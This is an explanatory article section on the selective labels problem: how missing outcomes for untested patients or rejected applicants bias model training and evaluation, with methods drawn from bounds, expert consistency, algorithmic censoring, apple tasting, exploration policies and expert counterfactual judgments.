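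Judges also seem to differ in skill. In Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. A researcher who assumed that these judges differed only in leniency would miss much of how they differ.

Random assignment is enough to justify the ranges in the previous section, without assuming monotonicity or equal skill. When B overlooks the sign, B's decisions alone are consistent with a disease rate between 2% and 82%. Adding A's decisions narrows the range to between 7% and 57%, which includes the true rate, but a range that wide may not help a hospital decide whom to test.

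### When experts agree

We can't learn anything from differences between doctors about patients whom every doctor leaves untested. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) propose using doctors' agreement to learn about such patients. Their method assumes that if experts almost never test patients with certain features, the experts are right to consider those patients healthy.

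An analyst trains a model to predict the experts' decisions, which the records show for everyone. If the predicted chance of a test is below a small cut-off, such as 5%, the analyst labels the patient healthy. The training data consist of these patients and the patients with test results. Inverse probability weighting can correct for the remaining differences between tested and untested patients if unrecorded information doesn't cause them.

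This is similar to labelling all untested patients as negative, but it does so only for those about whom experts seem certain. A patient whom half the doctors would test stays unlabelled if there is no test result.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tried the method on calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Their data covered 83,311 referrals of 47,305 children from 2010 to 2014. Call workers decided which referrals to investigate, and the model predicted whether authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The records included this outcome only for investigated referrals.

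The extra labels made little difference to the model's measured performance, because there were few calls that workers were almost certain to dismiss, and a model trained only on investigated calls already gave most of those calls low risks. In a second experiment, the researchers changed the decisions and outcomes so that workers dismissed many more calls and were always right to do so. The model trained only on investigated calls then gave misleading risks to the dismissed calls, and the extra labels corrected this. Evaluating the model on investigated calls alone didn't reveal the problem.

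The second experiment shows that the method can pass on expert knowledge when the experts are right. The researchers constructed the data so that the experts were right, so the experiment can't show whether experts are right in practice.

De-Arteaga and colleagues identify the method's main weakness, which is that experts may agree because they share a misconception or bias. If every doctor believes that young women with fatigue and no chest pain can't be having a heart attack, they will test almost none of them. The method will then label all these women healthy, and the model will learn the doctors' mistake with no contrary evidence, a harm that is greatest for the patients doctors test least.

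Experts can also agree for reasons unrelated to risk. One of the paper's examples is defendants who are legally ineligible for bail. Every judge detains them because the law requires it. In a hospital, doctors might agree not to perform angiography on patients with failing kidneys, because the dye could harm them. Labelling these patients healthy would be wrong, even if the doctors were highly skilled.

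A low testing rate is particularly weak evidence that patients are healthy when doctors seldom test anyone. In the emergency department that Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied, doctors tested 4.7% of patients in the middle risk band, and 7.0% of those tests were positive. Because 4.7% is just below the 5% cut-off, a method that used only the testing rate in each band would label every untested patient in that band healthy.

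A low average testing rate can also conceal disagreement. If one doctor in ten tests 40% of a certain kind of patient and the others test none, the average is 4%, which looks like near-unanimity. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, a 2021 follow-up by De-Arteaga and other researchers, estimates how much each expert's decisions influence the predicted decision. This helps distinguish wide agreement from the habits of a few experts, but it can't detect a bias that all of them share.

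### Bounds and limits on unrecorded information

Analysts who trust neither the differences between doctors nor their agreement can still report what the records rule out. If A and B are again groups of patients, the possible disease rates still range from 7% to 57% in A and from 4% to 84% in B. The analyst can no longer assume that both groups have the same risk, so the ranges can't be combined. The disease could be anywhere from 53 percentage points less common in B than in A to 77 points more common.

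Rambachan and colleagues narrow such ranges by limiting how much tested and untested patients with the same record can differ. The true risk is

risk = share tested × risk among tested + share untested × risk among untested.

Only the last factor is unknown. The analyst assumes it lies between some lower and upper multiple of the risk among tested patients. If both multiples are 1, results are missing at random given the recorded features.

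| Assumed risk of untested patients, compared with tested ones | Range for A | Range for B |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 7–57% | 4–84% |
| No higher | 7–14% | 4–20% |
| No higher, and at least a third as high | 9.3–14% | 9.3–20% |
| No higher, and at least half as high | 10.5–14% | 12–20% |
| Equal | 14% | 20% |

The true risk is 10% in both groups. Assuming that untested patients are no sicker than tested ones removes most of the uncertainty but doesn't show which group is sicker. The ranges in the third row are narrower and still include the true risk. In the fourth row, both ranges are too high because untested patients are less than half as likely to be sick as tested ones. Narrower ranges therefore aren't better unless the analyst has good reason to believe the assumed limits.

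Other sensitivity analyses set limits on how strongly unrecorded information could affect the decision to test. Rambachan and colleagues argue that such limits are hard to choose when people made the decisions, especially when several people did. They show how to convert these limits into limits on the outcome, which an analyst may find easier to compare with medical knowledge.

A proxy outcome that the hospital records for everyone, such as a cardiac event within 30 days, can also put limits on the risk among untested patients. This assumes that the proxy matches true disease status equally often in tested and untested patients. Suppose that in A the proxy matches for 86% of tested patients, and 3% of untested patients have an event. The risk among untested patients must then be between 11% and 17%.

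The true figure in the example is 6%, so the assumption fails. When events are rare, most mismatches are sick patients who had no event, so assuming equal mismatch rates is close to assuming that tested and untested patients are equally sick. An analyst should check the assumption before relying on a proxy, even an accurate one.

### How much can the limits change a real evaluation?

Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to 372,346 applications for personal loans from Commonwealth Bank of Australia, made between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third led to a loan, and 2.0% of those borrowers defaulted within five months. They evaluated a credit model trained only on applications that led to loans. They assumed that applicants who did not get loans were at least as likely to default as borrowers with the same recorded features, and varied how much more likely to default they could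 be.

If the two groups of applicants were equally likely to default, the model's AUC was 0.637. If the other applicants could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705. Even with this moderate allowance for unrecorded information, it is unclear whether the model is reasonably useful or only slightly better than chance.

The researchers also compared the model's errors by income. Its mean squared error was 0.169 for applicants below the median income and 0.136 for those above it. They then calculated a breakdown point, the smallest difference between borrowers and other applicants that could make this gap disappear. Other applicants would have to be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as borrowers with the same features. Someone who knows the lending market can judge whether that is plausible more easily than whether unrecorded information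 exists at all.

The errors are surprisingly large, since a model that predicted a 2% risk for everyone would have a mean squared error of about 0.02 among borrowers. The evaluated model may therefore have been badly calibrated, or the evaluation data may have included many more defaults. The example shows how a breakdown point works, but it is weaker evidence about how a well-calibrated credit score performs across income groups.

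Limits can also change which people a model selects. In a separate analysis, the researchers built a cautious credit score that assumed other applicants could be up to twice as likely to default. If the bank lent only to the third of applicants with the lowest predicted risk, switching to this score would change the decision for 10.1% of applications. A hospital could similarly check whether different limits change which patients it would call back for testing. If they don't, the hospital may not need to know exactly how much unrecorded information matters.

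### Finding a better model without knowing the missing outcomes

A hospital may only need to know whether it can replace its current model with a better one. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* looks for a replacement that makes fewer errors in both groups without widening the gap between the groups in the share of people flagged. The paper makes no assumptions about why outcomes are missing.

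The proof assumes the case least favourable to any replacement, in which the current model is right about every untested patient. If a replacement still makes fewer errors in both groups, it will do so whatever the missing outcomes are. The paper shows how to find the replacement with the largest guaranteed improvement. If none exists, the current model might still be improvable, but the data aren't enough to prove it.

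Suppose the current model flags 100 patients with the same record. Doctors test 80 of them and find that 64 are healthy and 16 are sick. A replacement model that stops flagging these patients would correct 64 errors. It would create 16 errors among tested patients and at most 20 among untested ones, so it would make at least 28 fewer errors.

If doctors had tested only 40 of the 100 and found the same proportions, the replacement would correct 32 errors but might create as many as 68. An improvement is guaranteed only if, in each group, more than half of all the patients whose classification changes have a test result that contradicts the current model.

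That standard is hard to meet for medical tests. In the heart study by Mullainathan and Obermeyer, doctors tested only 38.3% of patients even in the highest risk band. If a hospital classified patients by these bands alone, no replacement could meet the standard, even if the current model made many mistakes. The method is more promising where most patients have a result, such as blood cultures in intensive care. The method treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally serious, so a hospital that cares more about missed disease would need a different version.

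## What happens when the model decides who is tested, and what new data would help?

If a hospital lets a model guide testing, the model's predictions determine which test results it is later trained on. A patient with a low predicted risk doesn't get a test, so no result can show that the prediction was wrong. When the hospital retrains the model, any such error remains.

### How an error sustains itself

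Suppose a hospital trains a model on the earlier two-group data and labels untested patients as negative. The model predicts a risk of 7% in A and 4% in B, although the true risk is 10% in both. From the second year, the hospital tests everyone with a predicted risk of at least 5% and nobody else. Another 1,000 patients arrive in each group every year, and the hospital retrains the model on all the data so far.

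| Year | Tests in A | Cases found in A | A's learned risk | Tests in B | Cases found in B | B's learned risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (clinicians decide) | 500 | 70 | 7% | 200 | 40 | 4% |
| 2 (model decides) | 1,000 | 100 | 8.5% | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| 3 (model decides) | 1,000 | 100 | 9% | 0 | 0 | 1.3% |
| 4 (model decides) | 1,000 | 100 | 9.3% | 0 | 0 | 1% |

A's learned risk approaches the true risk. In B, each year adds 1,000 patients labelled healthy, so the data increasingly seem to support not testing them. After four years, the hospital has missed 360 of B's 400 cases.

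Training only on tested patients would have avoided this, because the first estimate for B would have been 20%. The hospital would then test everyone in B in the second year, and the estimate would fall to 140/1,200, or 11.7%. An overestimate leads to tests that correct it, but an underestimate can last indefinitely. For example, 20 tests of patients with an unusual symptom might all come back negative, which happens 12% of the time if the true risk is 10%. A model that estimates these patients' risk separately would put it at zero. The hospital would then stop testing them, and the estimate would never change.

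### Algorithmic censoring

Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023) formalize this loop in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*. Their system fits a model to the labelled data, accepts everyone whose predicted probability of a good outcome is above a threshold, adds those people's outcomes to the data, and repeats. It censors people with features x if every later model rejects them, so nobody ever observes their outcomes. Disparate censorship is milder, since it only requires one group to get fewer tests than another. Rejecting the censored people may be correct, because they might have had bad outcomes (or, in medicine, no disease), but the system never collects the data needed to check.

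Censoring can begin when the first training data lack positive cases from a group, when an institution raises its threshold, or when a group's features change after training. Label errors can also cause it. In one of the paper's examples, 70 of 100 people have the positive outcome, but 40% of those 70 are mislabeled as negative. The recorded rate is then 42%, so a system with a 50% threshold rejects all 100.

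Chien and colleagues simulated lending over 12 periods, with 100 new applicants in each, to see whether retraining fixes the problem. They removed all the creditworthy members of one group from the initial data. In the first of eight settings, the system never approved anyone from that group, while a system with representative initial data approved 58.6% of the group's applicants. Across all eight settings, approval rates for the group were 0% to 2.7% when its creditworthy members were missing from the initial data and 33.5% to 65.5% when the data were representative.

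The usual check on accuracy didn't reveal the problem. In the first setting, the censoring system had an AUC of 0.795 among the applicants it accepted, slightly higher than the other system's 0.779. Among all applicants, its AUC was 0.671, compared with 0.777 for the other system.

These results are all simulated, and the researchers created the initial gap. The simulations show that retraining may fail to correct an error, but not how often this happens in hospitals. The closest the paper comes to real-world evidence is an estimate that about 26 million US consumers are in a similar trap, unable to get credit without a credit history or build a history without credit. That figure doesn't show how much lending models contribute to the trap. In a hospital, the loop may be weaker than in the simulations, because clinicians can order tests that the model doesn't recommend.

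### Apple tasting

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) studied the simplest version of this problem. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) describes the setup, in which a learner sees one apple at a time and either tastes it or throws it away. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. In medicine, tasting corresponds to ordering a test, and a good apple corresponds to a patient who has the disease.

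Missing feedback can make an easy problem hard. Suppose a disease affects exactly one of an unlimited number of kinds of patient, and the hospital doesn't know which. If it eventually learned every patient's true status, it would make at most one mistake. If it learns only from tests, the number of mistakes can grow with the square root of the number of patients. The reverse problem, in which every kind of patient but one has the disease, stays easy because the hospital can test everyone, and the first negative result identifies the exception.

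Helmbold and colleagues showed how to convert a method that learns from complete feedback into one that learns only from tests. If the original method orders at most M₊ unnecessary tests and misses at most M₋ sick patients, the converted one makes at most

M₊ + 2√(n × M₋)

mistakes on average over n patients. The second term comes from a trade-off. If the hospital tests a random share p of the patients whom the method would leave untested, it orders at most pn extra tests. When the method would miss a certain kind of sick patient, it learns of the error only once such a patient gets a random test, which takes 1/p patients on average. The expected number of missed cases is therefore at most M₋/p. With 10,000 patients and M₋ = 4, the limits are:

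| Share tested at random | Extra tests | Sick patients missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 800 | 850 |
| 2% | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 40 | 1,040 |

The best choice is 2% if a missed case is as bad as one unnecessary test, and 10% if it is as bad as 25 unnecessary tests.

This guarantee assumes that some rule based on the record identifies every sick patient perfectly, which is unrealistic in medicine. Raman and colleagues show that learning is still possible without it. If a set of rules can be learned with complete feedback, the number of mistakes beyond those of its best rule grows only slightly faster than the square root of n, so the excess per patient shrinks towards zero.

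A learner can also choose the extra tests without randomness. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) gives a method that counts how often each candidate rule has called for a test that the learner skipped. Rules with higher counts get more weight, and the learner orders a test when the rules calling for one have enough combined weight. But if no rule is perfect, a deterministic method can make many more mistakes than a randomised one. For many sets of rules, if the best rule makes about 100 mistakes on 10,000 patients, a randomised method also makes on the order of 100, while a deterministic one makes on the order of 1,000 (ignoring constants and logarithms).

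### Giving every kind of patient some chance of a test

A strict cut-off can prevent a decision-maker from ever finding the best rule. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) simulates a bank that profits if borrowers repay at least 70% of its loans. The bank first lends only to people above some credit score, then uses their repayments to train a model that decides who gets later loans. Scores ranged from 300 to 820. When the initial cut-off was 650 or higher, the model's decisions were essentially useless, even though the simulation drew 10,000 scores. The model had to extrapolate from high-scoring borrowers to everyone else.

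Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that repeated retraining can't reach the best rule if the first rule is too strict and no later rule accepts anyone the previous one would have rejected. They propose an "exploring" policy, which gives every kind of person some chance of acceptance. They consider fully random decisions unacceptable, but an exploring policy doesn't require them. It could even follow a fixed schedule, such as accepting every tenth person who would otherwise be rejected.

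An exploring policy gives a hospital overlap by design. The policy also sets the testing probabilities, so the hospital doesn't have to estimate them, and random selection can't depend on signs that nobody recorded. As with randomly withheld alerts, the hospital needs to keep tests that clinicians order on their own initiative separate in the analysis.

In the two-group example, the hospital could test a random 5% of B's patients each year. This would take 50 tests and find about five cases. Because one in 20 patients is tested, each case counts 20 times, so the estimated risk is about 10%. The first year's estimate would have an 89% chance of exceeding the 5% threshold and restoring testing in B. But the hospital must weight these results or train only on tested patients. If it kept labelling untested patients negative, five cases among 1,000 patients would give a risk of 0.5%, and the extra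 tests would not correct the model.

Chien and colleagues tried accepting 1% of rejected applicants uniformly at random. In the first setting, the approval rate for the censored group rose from zero to 14.6%, and the AUC among all applicants rose from 0.671 to 0.738. They also tried favouring applicants with the lowest predicted chance of repayment. This raised the group's approval rate to 21.3% in the same setting but did worse than uniform selection in three of the eight settings. In two of those three, it approved only 1.2% of the group, compared with about 12% under uniform selection. Uniform selection is therefore safer when nobody knows where the model is wrong.

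Accepting people at random can still be a very slow way to learn about a small group. If a system rejects 100 people per period and only one belongs to the censored group, accepting 1% of those rejected at random will reveal one outcome from that group every 100 periods on average.

### When is the information worth the cost?

Suppose testing is worthwhile if it finds at least one case per 20 tests, or 5%. A hospital thinks the risk for a new kind of patient is either 1% or 8%, with equal probability. The average is 4.5%, so a hospital that considered only today's patients wouldn't test them.

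Testing 100 of them would find 4.5 cases on average and cost the equivalent of five, for an expected loss of half a case. But the results would almost always show which risk is right. If it is 8%, testing the next 1,000 such patients would find 80 cases at a cost equivalent to 50, for a gain of 30. There is an even chance that the risk is 8%, so the information is worth nearly 15 cases, far more than the half a case lost on average in getting it.

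*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) finds the best policy when everyone looks alike and only the overall success rate is unknown. If later people count somewhat less than present ones, the best policy at first accepts people even when their estimated success rate is a little too low to justify acceptance on its own. As results accumulate, there is less left to learn and the cut-off rises. Once the estimate falls below the cut-off, the policy permanently stops accepting people. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) shows that if there are several kinds of people, it is best to run a separate policy of this sort for each kind.

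Stopping exploration for good risks abandoning a group after an unlucky run of results. Wei proves that if later people count as much as present ones, the best policy always gives everyone some chance of acceptance. So whether a hospital should ever stop exploring depends partly on how much weight it gives future patients.

The calculation can also disadvantage small groups. If only 20 more patients of the new kind will ever arrive, knowing their risk is worth at most 0.3 cases, less than the half a case given up to find out. A hospital that wants its model to be equally accurate for every group will have to test more members of small groups than this calculation justifies.

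### Random and universal testing in practice

Tax authorities already collect data this way. The US Internal Revenue Service audits a random sample of returns through its National Research Program, in addition to the returns it selects because they look suspicious. The random audits reveal errors in returns that the usual selection would have missed, and the agency uses them to update its selection formula. Some honest taxpayers have to go through an audit so that the agency can collect this data.

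Some medical programmes go further and test everyone. Hospitals in many countries test nearly all newborns for a set of rare disorders. Some US states at first tested only babies from groups they considered at risk of sickle cell disease. These states missed some affected babies, partly because staff couldn't reliably judge a baby's ancestry, and all states now test every newborn. A heel-prick blood test makes this practical. But coronary angiography is invasive, so randomly assigning it to people who seem healthy would be hard to justify.

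A hospital could instead use a safer test, such as troponin, or limit random testing to patients just below the usual threshold. Both options provide less information, because a troponin test can miss a narrowed artery that hasn't yet damaged the heart, and patients near the threshold may differ from those far below it. The hospital could also offer randomly chosen patients a reminder or a small reward for taking a test, like the food vouchers in the South African HIV survey, while leaving them free to decline.

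### Using later events

When extra testing isn't possible, linked records from other hospitals and death registers may show which untested patients later became ill, as in the study of untested heart patients. If one in five missed cases in B leads to a recorded event, the hospital would see 20 events a year among 1,000 untested patients, or 2%. By the fourth year, the model estimates B's risk at only 1%, so the hospital can tell from these events that the estimate is too low.

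Relabelling those 20 patients as positive wouldn't be enough to end the loop, because 2% is still below the 5% testing threshold. The hospital would also need to know what share of missed cases lead to an event. Some random tests could help establish this if doctors could ethically delay treating some of the cases they find. Usually they can't, so the share has to come from outside research.

### Asking experts what would have happened

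Some missing outcomes can't be recovered by testing or follow-up. Doctors often withdraw life support from comatose patients after a cardiac arrest because they expect a poor outcome. The patients then die, which seems to confirm the prediction, and no one can learn whether they would have recovered if life support had continued. This feedback loop comes from doctors' judgments rather than a model's.

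Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 experts to judge what would have happened if treatment had continued. This was unknown for 1,431 of the 2,391 patients treated at one US centre, because doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 and 564 had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Counting all 1,431 as recoveries would raise the recovery rate from 26% to 86%, a range too wide to be useful.

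Groups of three or four experts reviewed each case by video. Each expert then independently estimated the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and surviving to leave hospital, using a seven-level scale from "no chance" to "more likely than not". In 36.2% of cases, all the experts put the chance below 1%. In 15.9%, all of them put it at 1% or more, and in the remaining 47.9% they disagreed about whether it was below 1%.

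The experts were fairly consistent when they unknowingly reviewed 34 cases a second time. They also reviewed 30 patients who had recovered, without being told the outcome, and never put the chance of recovery in a category below 25–50%. This shows that they could recognise patients who would do well, but not whether their low estimates, which matter most here, were right. They knew that the patients with unknown outcomes had died, and they had developed their expertise in a system where such predictions are rarely tested.

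*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, from August 2026, uses these judgments to train and evaluate prediction models. It covers 2,497 patients from the same registry, 1,068 with known outcomes and 1,429 without. The researchers converted the experts' ratings to probabilities and averaged them for each patient. They then trained neural networks on the known outcomes and, for patients with unknown outcomes, penalized predictions that differed from the experts' average.

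The table uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better.

| Model | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average distance from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained on known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Decision trees that also use expert averages as labels | 0.878 | 0.173 | 16 points |
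| Neural network with a moderate penalty | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Neural network with a strong penalty | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

All four models rank patients with known outcomes almost equally well, so the AUC doesn't show how much they disagree about patients with unknown outcomes. The network trained only on known outcomes gives these patients far better chances of recovery than the experts do. One likely reason is that 68% of the patients it was trained on had recovered.

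The two networks with a penalty agreed more closely with the experts, but their Brier scores were worse than the 0.218 obtained by predicting a 68% chance of recovery for every patient with a known outcome. The expert judgments were only part of the cause, because these networks also gave 8 and 32 times the normal weight to patients known not to have recovered, which lowered the networks' predictions. The strong penalty also lowered predictions for patients whom every expert had given more than a 1% chance. Agreement with experts is therefore a poor target on its own, especially since no one knows how accurate the experts were.

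Experts could similarly review the charts of patients who never had a heart test and estimate what it would have shown. The reviews take time (the cardiac arrest study's took 1,032 hours), and experts may overlook the same things as the clinicians who decided not to test, just as experts who agree in past decisions can. Unlike the cardiac arrest researchers, though, a hospital can offer the test to a random sample of new patients, ask experts to judge their charts without seeing the results, and measure how often the experts are right in each group.
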